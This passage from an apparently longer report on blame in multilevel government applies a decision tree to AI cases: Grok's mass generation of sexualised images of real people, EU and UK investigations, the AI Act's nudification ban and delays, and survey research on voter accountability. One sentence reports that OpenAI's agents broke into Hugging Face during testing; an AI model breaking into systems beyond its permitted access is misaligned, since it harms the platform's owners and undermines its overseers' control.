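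The later history of Frontex is the best evidence for the tree. A 2016 reform greatly expanded the agency's powers, and the share of blame placed on named EU institutions rose from 11% to 42%. Comparing the same policy before and after a reform removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between policies such as sanctions and carbon permits, but other events may also have contributed to the rise. The 2015 migration crisis came between the two periods, and in the following years reporters linked Frontex to illegal pushbacks of asylum seekers, which would have damaged any agency's reputation.

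The ten cases also allow a rough check on the view that the EU diffuses blame. Of the 1,668 statements, 968 (58%) blamed a named government or institution. More than a third of those 968 came from the later border case, however, and without it the share falls to almost exactly half (602 of 1,203). Hood and the others therefore seem to have been about half right. The count cannot show how common each game is in the EU as a whole, because the researchers chose the cases to differ on the factors in the tree.

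### Whether the blame reaches the right people

Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues conclude that European blame games can help hold politicians to account, because blame tends to move towards those actually responsible. This conclusion calls for the most caution where national authorities carry out a shared policy.

In newspaper coverage of the asylum system, for example, about 72% of the blame assigned to named governments fell on southern countries, chiefly Greece and Italy. Their authorities did treat many asylum seekers badly. But an EU rule gave them most of the work, and northern governments that benefited from it resisted reform. The newspapers reported this too, and some described the southern states as overwhelmed or abandoned, but they still named those states most often.

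Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues accept that an implementing body may be only partly responsible, and that the public may never find out who rejected a better policy. In such cases, the most visible body gets the blame. Something similar happens to the operator in a moral crumple zone, although a national government has far more power to defend itself than a safety driver. A city that runs an AI system under national and European rules would be exposed to blame in the same way, even if the rules were at fault.

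There is also little direct evidence that the public learns who is responsible. If citizens found out gradually, one might expect blame to shift during a controversy. But when Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues divided each case into four periods, the predicted kind of target already dominated in the first. They infer that politicians expect the public to find out and so choose plausible targets from the start. It is equally possible that journalists knew from the start which body was in charge. Newspaper coverage can't show which explanation is right, and surveys of what citizens know are less encouraging.

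Both studies used quality newspapers, which only some citizens read. Wydra notes that these papers have about two million readers a day in Germany, while the major tabloids reach about three times as many. Voters who get their news elsewhere may re-elect a government that the quality press treats as a renegade, and even reward it for defending national interests. Neither study included a national newspaper from southern or eastern Europe. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl checked their results against Politico Europe and found the same order, but its readers follow EU affairs closely. Greek or Italian papers might well have blamed the north more for the asylum system.

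The range of subjects is also narrow, as four of the book's ten cases concern migration. Wydra adds that people in different countries may not agree on what the failure was, which matters for the first question in the tree. Critics of the asylum system could say that Italy broke the rules or that the rules were unfair, and each side stood to gain from its own description.

Federal states may work differently from the EU. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl note that party ties between levels are usually stronger within a country and may outweigh loyalty to one's own level. A governor might spare a president from the same party and blame one from the other party. We cannot tell which loyalty mattered more in the dispute over Hurricane Katrina, because Louisiana's governor was a Democrat and President George W. Bush was a Republican, so both loyalties gave her reason to blame him. The model could still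 work in a federation if party were added as a factor, which Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl left for later research.

Neither study had a coding category for private companies, so if every level of government blames the vendor of an AI system, neither the model nor the tree would predict the main target of blame. Both could still help predict which public body people will blame for buying, approving or failing to supervise the system.

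## Two European cases: Grok's sexualised images and the delayed AI Act

Two recent cases allow a rough test of Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues' decision tree on AI. Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, caused harm by producing millions of sexualised images of real people. The EU's AI Act, which has run late and drawn complaints about its cost, is a case of disappointment. The original research did not cover these cases, so applying the tree to them is new. The evidence here comes from official pages and a few press statements, which are too few for a count like the original study's count of accusations in newspapers.

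### Grok's images and the first responses

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the AI company of Elon Musk, who also owns X. In late December 2025, Grok began fulfilling requests to undress people in photographs. Users would reply to a woman's picture on X and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would post the altered image publicly. The people in these images included a 12-year-old actress and the mother of one of Musk's children, according to the Irish Examiner's *Global outrage over Grok AI images on X* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including over 23,000 that appeared to show children (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*).

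Musk at first found the trend funny. After an international outcry, he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", and a spokesperson for X repeated the warning. X also stopped visitors from scrolling through the stream of new images on Grok's page, but Grok kept making them.

X has its EU base in Ireland. On 2 January 2026 the Irish Examiner asked Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, about the images. The regulator replied that sharing intimate images without consent was illegal and that people should report it to the police or a national hotline. This was correct, but the regulator, like X, treated the problem as one between users and victims. By the following week the regulator was in contact with the European Commission, and the regulator's digital services commissioner, John Evans, said that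 X could face hefty fines.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, moved faster. The Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied in time, and by the end of that week it had restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 15 January Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's announcement that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, but kept the investigation open.

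Malaysia briefly blocked Grok, and Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images. The Commission opened its own case on 26 January. By then X had changed its safeguards twice, but an official told reporters the changes had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

### Who had power over X

The Commission's case is based on the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, must assess the "systemic risks" of their services and reduce them. Only the Commission can enforce these duties. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that X may have been required to send the Commission a special report on Grok before launching the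 chatbot's features on X.

The Irish regulator enforces X's other DSA duties, unless the Commission has opened a case on the same breach. It is also helping the Commission with the Grok investigation, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. National police forces investigate people who make or share illegal images. The Commission therefore had the most power over X's decision to add Grok, but a victim who wanted an image removed or a user punished had to go to X or national authorities.

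The law also gave the Commission good grounds for a case against X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, read X's three annual risk reports under the DSA and found that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from Grok's legal and technical links with the platform that it is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it in both cases, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product.

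### Where the investigations stand

Almost a year after the images appeared, none of the main European investigations has reached a public finding about Grok.

| Investigator | Subject | Opened | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | 26 January 2026 | No decision by 3 December |
| Ofcom | Whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content | 12 January 2026 | No findings by 14 October; next update due before the end of the year |
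| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Whether xAI lawfully used people's images and other data | Early February 2026 | No conclusion by 11 May |
| Coimisiún na Meán | X's age checks and parental controls, not Grok | 8 September 2026 | Under way |

Ofcom narrowed its case against X in October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had found some pornography on X open to accounts that had not proved their age. The fault was not directly connected to Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case without making a finding, to concentrate on X's duties on illegal content. If the evidence supports a breach, Ofcom will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On the day it narrowed the case,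 Ofcom also warned X that it was still concerned about illegal hate and terrorist content, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported.

The Commission has reached results in other cases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) lists preliminary findings against Meta, TikTok and four pornography sites, and a fine for the online marketplace Temu, which the Commission set at €200 million. Several of those cases began in 2024, so they don't show that the Commission is going easy on Grok. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine the company €120 million.

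Political pressure may still have slowed the work. After that fine, Musk called for the EU to be abolished, with support from senior members of the Trump administration. Vergnolle writes that American officials are pressing Europe to scale back enforcement. No public evidence shows whether this affected the Grok case.

### Whom people blamed for the images

The tree's first question is what type of failure occurred. The EU had a law in place that did not prevent the harm; governments had not blocked a decision or refused to comply with one. EU institutions and governments made the DSA together, so the tree's prediction depends on who carries it out. The Commission, with Irish help, is mainly responsible for enforcing the duties that X is most likely to have breached. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues classified border control from 2016 in the same way. The tree therefore predicts a scapegoat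 game, with the Commission as the chief target. A researcher who gave more weight to the police and the Irish regulator would predict a diffusion game instead.

Nine statements by named people or companies show a different pattern. Most come from the Irish Examiner, one from PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X*, and one from a Euronews (2026) report on the new EU ban.

| Speaker | Target | Statement |
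|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk and X | Users | Anyone who makes illegal content with Grok will face consequences |
| Maya Jama, British television presenter | Users | Some of the people asking for such images are "sick" |
| Gary Gannon, Irish opposition politician | X | The feature was a "foreseeable and preventable outcome of design choices" |
| Henna Virkkunen, Commission executive vice-president | X | X may have made citizens "collateral damage" of its service |
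| Suzanne Vergnolle, researcher on platform law | X | X left Grok out of its risk reports |
| Sarah Benson, head of Women's Aid in Ireland | X, and Europe in general | X hid the images instead of stopping them; Europe is "moving too slowly" |
| Alex Cooney, head of the charity CyberSafeKids | The Irish regulator, and regulation in general | An obvious breach should not take long to establish |
| Michael McNamara, Irish member of the European Parliament | The state of the law | There had been "a big lack of legal certainty" |
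| Micheál Martin, Irish prime minister | Nobody in particular | The practice was "unacceptable" |

Four of the nine blamed X, and none mainly blamed the Commission. The two who criticised public bodies chose different ones, and Cooney was mostly urging the Irish regulator to act rather than accusing it of failure. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2026) reported criticism in *X's Grok case exposes EU digital enforcement pitfalls* that "the EU" had not moved decisively. Such an unspecific target is typical of a diffusion game. Nine statements, most from a single Irish newspaper, cannot show how Europeans as a whole divided the blame, but they make it unlikely that the press treated the Commission as a scapegoat in January.

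Blame may shift towards the Commission if it never reaches a decision. Vergnolle already argues that failing to secure real consequences would cast doubt on the whole DSA. But a shift a year later would differ from the ten earlier cases, where the predicted target drew the most blame from the start.

The Irish government could have blamed Brussels, as national governments mostly did over border control, but it seems not to have done so. Irish ministers condemned the images, sought a meeting with X and promised to update Irish law where necessary. One likely reason is that blaming X offends neither a fellow government nor the Commission.

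### Britain, without a level above

Britain left the EU before the DSA existed, so no supranational body could take over the case or the blame. A single national regulator, Ofcom, enforces Britain's Online Safety Act. If having several levels of government were the main reason for slow and scattered responses, Britain should have done noticeably better.

Ofcom opened its case two weeks before the Commission but has not finished sooner. British authorities also divided the matter among themselves. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) described itself as one of the first regulators in the world to act and set out the limits of its power over chatbots. The Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with one another. Computing's *How many regulators does it take to tackle deepfake pornography?* explains that Ofcom could investigate X for letting the images spread but had little power over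 xAI for generating an image in a private chat. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, took on the image generation because making a fake image of a real person uses that person's data.

Ofcom was thus pointing to a law that Parliament had written. In response, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the government would make it illegal for companies such as xAI to supply tools for creating sexual images without consent. The government also made creating such an image a crime; previously, prosecutors had to rely on an intent to share it.

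Regulators can therefore divide a case by subject as well as by level. Britain had fewer possible targets for blame than the EU, but the public still had to work out which of two regulators, if either, could act against a chatbot. The comparison is limited because both investigations concern the same company and the same new technology, which may have slowed them equally.

### The EU's new ban

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *X's Grok deepfakes scandal has seen limber lawmaking eclipse regulatory response* that by May several governments had opened investigations and none had concluded one, while the scandal had already prompted hurried changes to the law in Britain and the EU. On 7 May, negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council agreed to add a prohibition to the AI Act. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026.

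The new rule bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. It covers selling a system for that purpose, selling one without reasonable safety measures, and using one to make such images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, said the ban "is not a strict prohibition" because it concerns what a system is intended for and how people use it, rather than the technology (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

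Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still open to users in the EU a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), but one day is too short to judge a ban. Vergnolle raises a better objection by asking whether Europe needed another rule or only vigorous enforcement of existing ones. This objection is strong for X but weaker for the small websites, because the DSA's systemic-risk duties apply only to very large platforms, while the new ban covers any company that offers such a tool in the EU.

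In Weaver's terms, a ban on using AI to undress children in images is a popular position to switch to. Lawmakers can claim credit at once and leave enforcement to others. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament. If the websites stay open, the blame will fall on the bodies that enforce the AI Act, many of which were not ready.

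### Who enforces the AI Act

The Act divides enforcement between the Commission's AI Office and authorities in the 27 member states. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. National market surveillance authorities supervise most finished systems on sale or in use. The table lists the main duties and the dates now in force.

| Duty | Main enforcer | Applies from |
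|---|---|---|
| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on nudification systems | National authorities | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content | National authorities | 2 August 2026; some marking duties from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as in hiring or education | National authorities | 2 December 2027 |
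| High-risk AI inside products, such as lifts or toys | National authorities | 2 August 2028 |

The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same work for the EU's own institutions. A chatbot such as Grok involves both main enforcers, because the same company makes the model and the finished system. The original Act lets the AI Office supervise such systems, and this year's amendment revised the Office's powers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. In June, Lithuania's communications regulator told Soares that the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities was still not fully defined.

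Since August the Commission has been able to inspect a general-purpose model, restrict its sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Late authorities and late standards

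By August 2025, each member state had to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that check certain high-risk systems. On 17 June 2026, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, listed nine states that had named both. Another twelve had named one or made partial progress, and six had named neither. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

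The law firm CMS gives a very different account in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, writing that the member states complied. The two accounts probably count different things. Existing product inspectors will police AI inside machines, toys and medical devices, and every country has many of them, so a country can have a very long list even if no one has taken charge of the new rules yet.

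Naming an authority also does not give it power. Berdaï said in June that "until national laws are voted, we are not competent to enforce the AI Act", and that Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had passed such laws. Her office could act against sexualised deepfakes only through data protection law. In August the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office had started to enforce the Act "together with national authorities", but in much of the EU those authorities were probably not yet enforcing it.

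The technical standards were late too. They turn a broad legal duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into tests that an engineer can run. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's 2025 deadline, so companies faced duties for 2026 without the standards meant to help them comply.

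EU lawmakers then postponed the high-risk duties. Most of these were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products a year later. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. It delayed the first group by sixteen months and the second by twelve. In the invented city, the high-risk duties would not apply to the fraud checker's vendor until 2 December 2027, because the first group includes systems that decide on access to essential public benefits.

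### Who blames whom for the cost and the delay

Businesses and some national politicians have blamed Brussels for rules that are too complicated or came too early. In June 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, criticised the EU for bringing the Act into effect before the standards existed. In July executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, who had written a report for the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness, called for a pause of the high-risk stage.

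In July 2025 the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause and no grace period. By November the Commission had proposed the postponement, and the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) later presented it as part of a "simplification agenda to boost Europe's competitiveness". This resembles the staged retreat that Hood and colleagues expected of ministers, except that the Commission never admitted a mistake. Its official reason for the new dates was to have standards and other support in place first, according to a copy of the announcement published by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*). The standards were indeed missing, but this reason also passes some of the blame to the bodies that write them.

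Others complain that the Commission does too little. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He said this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The incident is a poor test of enforcement because it happened while OpenAI was testing models, and the Act generally exempts testing before release. Voss also faulted the Commission for neglecting liability for AI. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

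Member states get less blame than their record might suggest. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission may open infringement proceedings against any state that fails to name an authority. The trackers report how many states are late and the press repeats the numbers, but few people outside the field could name any of the six states that had done nothing by June.

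### The case for the Act

Virkkunen, who is in charge of the Commission's technology policy, argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. A hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic system if somebody has to check it before sale. Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra considers Europe's risk-based model the most sustainable in the long run, because it provides the means to manage dangers that AI developers themselves warn about. He wants the EU to apply the Act effectively and keep it up to date. McNamara defends both the Act and the postponement. He says in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement of the June vote that the postponement gave companies legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

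The Act's defenders can also point to its timing. By December 2026 the high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody can yet have measured the cost of complying with them. Europe's weakness in AI began before the Act, so it must have had other causes as well. Critics can reply that companies spend money preparing for a law, and that investors may stay away while its details are unclear. That reply supports Kristersson's complaint about missing standards more than it supports the claim that the duties are too heavy. It also weakens the case for the delay, because every change of dates adds to the uncertainty.

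The risk that delay will cause harm gets less attention in this dispute. If a hiring system rejects qualified people in 2027, the high-risk duties that might have prevented it will not yet apply, and nobody will be able to say how many such cases the original date would have avoided. Postponement suits politicians who want to avoid blame, because the people it harms may never connect the harm with the delay, while the companies that wanted relief know who granted it.

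### Where the decision tree fits and where it fails

The tree predicts a different blame game for the AI Act depending on what a critic thinks went wrong. If the problem is the cost of the rules, the tree predicts a diffusion game, because EU institutions and governments made the policy together and both carry it out. If the problem is weak supervision of general-purpose models, the tree predicts a scapegoat game, because an EU body carries out the policy. If the problem is the missing national authorities, the tree predicts a renegade game, because governments did not comply with a policy they had agreed to.

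The first prediction fits reasonably well. Kristersson and the company executives complained about EU rules in general and did not single out an institution or government. Voss's attack on the Commission fits the second prediction, although one critic is weak evidence.

The third prediction fails. By the June count, 18 of the 27 states had not fully complied, so no single government stood out as a renegade. By contrast, individual governments were blamed by name for failing to comply with the Paris climate targets. The tree may therefore need a further question about how many governments broke the rule and whether voters or journalists would notice any particular one that did.

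The tree's prediction for Grok was at best premature. The tree's largest gap is that it leaves out companies. In the Grok case, a company drew blame that might otherwise have gone to the Commission or Ireland. Companies were among the critics of the AI Act's cost, so politicians had no company to blame and complained about Brussels. A version of the tree for AI could start with whether the public can plausibly blame a company, then apply the existing questions only to the remaining blame.

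Even with that change, the tree would be easier to apply after a failure than before one. Different bodies enforce different duties under the AI Act, and critics choose which duty to complain about. If a chatbot harms a child next year, they could point to the model, the finished product or the platform that carried it. The same company might answer to the AI Office, a national authority and the Commission's DSA team. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who studied how the AI Act and the DSA apply to ChatGPT, recommends that the AI Office and the DSA team connect their risk assessments. That would at least leave fewer bodies able to say the matter belonged to another.

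## Whether citizens can tell which level of government is responsible

An official who blames another government for a failure takes a risk if voters know which government was responsible. Political scientists have used surveys about a hurricane, the economy and health care to study what voters know. None of this research concerns AI, where the division of duties between governments is newer and less familiar, so only some of the findings are likely to carry over.

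### Clarity of responsibility

Governments tend to lose votes when the economy does badly, but early comparisons between countries found only a weak and inconsistent effect. *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (Powell and Whitten, 1993) proposed that voters punish a government for a bad economy much more where they can easily see that it was in charge, so an average over all countries hides the effect. Countries differ in this clarity of responsibility, meaning how easily the public can see which actor made or carried out a decision.

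Powell and Whitten built an index of how clear responsibility is in a political system. Responsibility is less clear if several parties govern together, the governing parties are divided, the opposition controls a second chamber of parliament, or the government has no majority. Strong parliamentary committees and a federal constitution also reduce clarity. Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka (2002) added shorter-term factors to the index because clarity can change within one country over time.

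Federalism makes it harder to tell who is responsible because two governments often share power over the same subject. *Passing the buck?* (León, Jurado and Garmendia Madariaga, 2018) notes that constitutions rarely specify exactly which government does what. Voters therefore have to work harder to find out, and politicians can blame another level when things go badly and take the credit when they go well. The paper cites a 2006 comparison by Anderson, which found that the economy influences votes slightly less in federal countries than in unitary ones but did not test whether voter confusion was the reason.

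In the invented city, a vendor built the fraud checker, a national regulator approved it and an EU law set the regulator's task. If the council's own staff had written it under the council's rules, responsibility would be fairly clear, and residents angry about the 300 letters could vote against the mayor. They can still do that, but the regulator's director doesn't stand for election, and a vote in a national election would also reflect their views on many other issues.

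### The Hurricane Katrina studies

The dispute over the response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans, let researchers study how people divide blame between levels of government after a real failure.

*Assigning Blame* (Malhotra and Kuo, 2006) reports a May 2006 online survey of a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults. Respondents ranked seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Some respondents saw each official's party, others saw job titles, and others saw both. Showing the parties led people to blame officials of the opposite party. People who saw job titles made more principled judgements, which took account of what each official was supposed to do.

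The experiment shows the direction of these effects better than their size, because each version was given to a fairly small group of the 397 participants. Rankings also record only the order of blame, so someone who ranked the mayor fourth may have thought he deserved a great deal of blame or almost none.

Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, tested whether job titles made partisan disagreement worse and found that Republicans and Democrats changed their rankings in the same direction. The titles might have moved them in opposite directions, because the two groups disagree about how much the federal government should do and a title can remind people that an official works for it. The two groups may still have been as far apart after the change as before.

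Voters learn about disasters from news coverage in which politicians are already blaming each other, without being told what each official's duties are. After Katrina, national politicians said that the state had failed to call for help. *Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) found that people who followed the coverage closely were more likely to believe that this failure had greatly delayed federal aid. The effect was strongest among Republicans, whose party held the presidency.

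Gomez and Wilson (2008), in *Political Sophistication and Attributions of Blame in the Wake of Hurricane Katrina*, surveyed Louisiana residents. Those who knew less about politics tended to concentrate their blame on the president, while those who knew more were more likely to blame state officials. The better-informed residents may have understood that a state has its own duties in a disaster. But they may also have heard more of the federal government's case against the state, as the attentive people studied by Maestas and colleagues had. Neither study can fully separate knowledge of the facts from exposure to one side's version of them.

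*Blame Management* (2010) concludes that President George W. Bush received most of the blame for the slow response to Hurricane Katrina, and that his attempts to deflect it, including by pointing to the failings of state and city officials, made his position worse. His allies' account could persuade attentive Republicans, but much of the country still held him responsible.

### Party loyalty where duties overlap

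A job title can convey how a mayor's duties in a flood differ from a president's, but responsibility for a state's economy is much harder to divide between a governor and a president. Brown argues in *Are Governors Responsible for the State Economy?* that in such cases voters blame whichever level the opposing party controls.

Brown used an exit poll from 1982, when Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was president. In states with Democratic governors, Democrats were 40 percentage points more likely to blame Reagan alone than the governor alone. Republicans in those states were 20 points more likely to blame the governor, so the two parties' voters were about 60 points apart. In states with Republican governors, they were only 25 points apart, because Republicans had no Democrat to blame at either level.

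Party also affected how people saw economic conditions. In a 2006 survey, when the president was a Republican, Brown compared voters' ratings of their state's economy with their ratings of the national economy. For the same extra unemployment, Republicans in states with Democratic governors marked their state down two to three times as much as other voters did.

León and colleagues found a similar pattern in Europe. They combined surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014 in which people named their country's most important problem and said which level of government dealt with it. When the economy was doing badly, supporters of the national governing party were more likely to name regional governments in federal countries, but not in countries without a federal system. The question is an imperfect measure of blame because people may also have named the government that has the formal duty or the one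 they wish would act.

### How well Europeans judge who decides

Voters can be biased about blame and still know roughly which level of government is responsible for what. *Allocating responsibility in multilevel government systems* (Wilson and Hobolt, 2015) compared the answers of about 27,000 citizens of the 27 countries then in the EU with those of 117 experts on EU policy. In 2009, citizens scored how responsible their national government and the EU were for five policy areas, from 0 (no responsibility) to 10 (full responsibility). The experts answered the same questions in early 2010. The table gives the average scores, with those for interest rates split by whether a country used the euro.

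| Policy area | National government: experts | National government: citizens | EU: experts | EU: citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 8.1 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Economy | 5.9 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Immigration | 6.7 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Climate change | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Interest rates, euro countries | 2.4 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Interest rates, other countries | 4.5 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

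When citizens scored the EU's responsibility for each policy area, they ranked the areas in almost the same order as the experts did. They knew, for example, that the EU does more about climate change than about hospitals. But on interest rates in euro countries, which the European Central Bank had set for ten years, citizens scored the EU only 0.3 points above national governments. The experts scored it more than five points above.

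Wilson and Hobolt calculated each citizen's average distance from the experts across all the answers. If a French citizen gave the EU a 6 for interest rates and the experts' average was 8, the distance on that question was 2. The overall average was about 2.8 points, which is worse than the roughly 1.5 points for a person who answered 5 to every question. Citizens' averages look sensible partly because individual errors in opposite directions cancel out.

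*Blaming Europe?* (Hobolt, 2012), a lecture based on the same survey, sorts the answers into four groups. For health care, 70% of people held the national government mainly responsible, 20% saw responsibility as joint and 8% chose the EU. For interest rates, the figures were 37%, 33% and 26%. For each of the four policies shown, at most 4% held nobody responsible. People who are unsure which government is in charge seem to hold both levels responsible rather than conclude that nobody is.

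Political knowledge helped modestly, with the best-informed citizens 0.4 points closer to the experts than the least informed. Attitudes to the EU mattered more. The EU's strongest opponents were one point further from the experts than people with moderate or mixed views, and its strongest supporters were 0.4 points further away. Some of this difference may come from how people use scales. Those who choose 0 or 10 when asked about the EU may do the same when asked about responsibility, and the experts' averages were mostly near the middle. Wilson and Hobolt got the same results when they measured only the EU's responsibility relative to the national government's, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

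### How attitudes to the EU colour blame

Wilson and Hobolt found almost no correlation (0.03) between support for the EU and the responsibility people assigned to it. But supporters assign the EU more responsibility when they think the economy is improving, and opponents assign it more when they think the economy is worsening. Hobolt and Tilley (2014), in *Who's in charge?*, conclude that citizens' judgements reflect how the EU divides power, but that support for the EU influences those judgements more.

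*Listening to the Government* (Hobolt, Tilley and Wittrock 2011) shows how this happens through a laboratory experiment with 222 students and other people, recruited in the Oxford area in the summer of 2009. Participants read news articles about the British economy and health service. The news was either good or bad, and came from either a British minister or an EU commissioner. They then scored how responsible the British government and the EU were, again from 0 to 10.

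When the news came from a minister, participants' answers depended on whether they liked the government. The researchers' model predicts that a strong opponent of the government would rate its responsibility for the economy at 7.6 after bad news and 6.2 after good news. A strong supporter would rate it at 5.3 after bad news and 7.1 after good news. Participants also held the EU more responsible for news that confirmed their opinion of it.

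When the same news came from an EU commissioner, it had no such effect, even on people who supported the EU. Hobolt and colleagues suggest that participants found ministers more credible because voters can remove them. The participants were younger and better educated than British voters overall, and Britain was unusually Eurosceptic, so the result may not hold elsewhere. If it does, the Commission will find it hard to influence how people judge a failure of the AI Act, even when its account is accurate.

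### Whether divided power breaks electoral accountability

Many political scientists worry that voters cannot control governments that share power. The argument has six steps:

1. Elections give politicians a reason to govern well only if voters reward good results and punish bad ones.
2. To do that, voters have to know which politicians were responsible for a result.
3. When several levels of government share a subject, it takes time to find out who was responsible. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so few people make the effort.
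4. Politicians benefit from the confusion and add to it by blaming another level or taking credit for its work.
5. Voters fall back on their loyalties and blame the politicians they already dislike.
6. Politicians therefore lose few votes for the failures they cause, and have less reason to prevent them.

The evidence that voters' loyalties affect whom they blame is strong, since it comes from both surveys and experiments in the United States and Europe. The evidence that politicians blame other levels is more mixed. Hobolt analysed every speech on the economy by the heads of government of the United Kingdom, Germany and Ireland between 2008 and 2012, and found that they very rarely blamed the EU, even during the euro crisis. They preferred to say that all of Europe shared responsibility, and to claim successes for their own governments. Such claims also make it harder for voters to see who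 did what, and they are safer for a politician than an accusation that somebody could check.

One reply to this argument is that voters use information about roles when they have it. A job title was enough to make Malhotra and Kuo's respondents judge more fairly, and Malhotra found that this worked for both parties. Research on federal countries reviewed by Hobolt and colleagues also suggests that voters can tell levels of government apart reasonably well. But this knowledge often has little effect on their votes. Voters in Ontario and Scotland assigned issues to the right level fairly accurately but relied on these judgements much less when voting. An American study found that such judgements affected votes only when an issue was prominent and voters had identified the right level.

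Another reply is that public dispute informs citizens. Wilson and Hobolt found that citizens were about half a point closer to the experts in countries where the parties disagreed most about the EU, such as Sweden and Luxembourg, than in countries where they disagreed least, such as Estonia and Latvia. Citizens were also more accurate where news about the EU was more negative. Arguments attract attention, and people who hear a lot about the EU may learn what it does, even from its critics.

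The link with party disagreement is the more reliable of these two findings. It remained when Wilson and Hobolt compared citizens with experts from their own country, but the link with negative news was no longer statistically significant. Both findings come from comparing different countries at one time, so other differences between the countries could explain them. The Katrina research also shows that people can learn one side's story from a dispute as well as the facts.

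Together, the replies weaken the argument but do not refute it. Voters know something about who is responsible, and they learn more when a subject becomes prominent. But they use this knowledge unevenly, and party loyalty often overrides it.

In the EU, even better-informed voters would also have difficulty punishing those responsible. Hobolt found no evidence that voters who held the EU responsible for the economy rewarded or punished the main party group in the European Parliament for it. The Parliament has no clear governing party, and a vote for it is only loosely connected to who runs the Commission. People who blamed the EU for poor results instead trusted its institutions less. Hobolt and Tilley (2014), in *While voters might blame the EU for policy failures*, attribute this growing distrust to blame that voters cannot turn into punishment. Officials in charge of a particular policy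 also learn little from general distrust of the EU.

### What surveys show about AI

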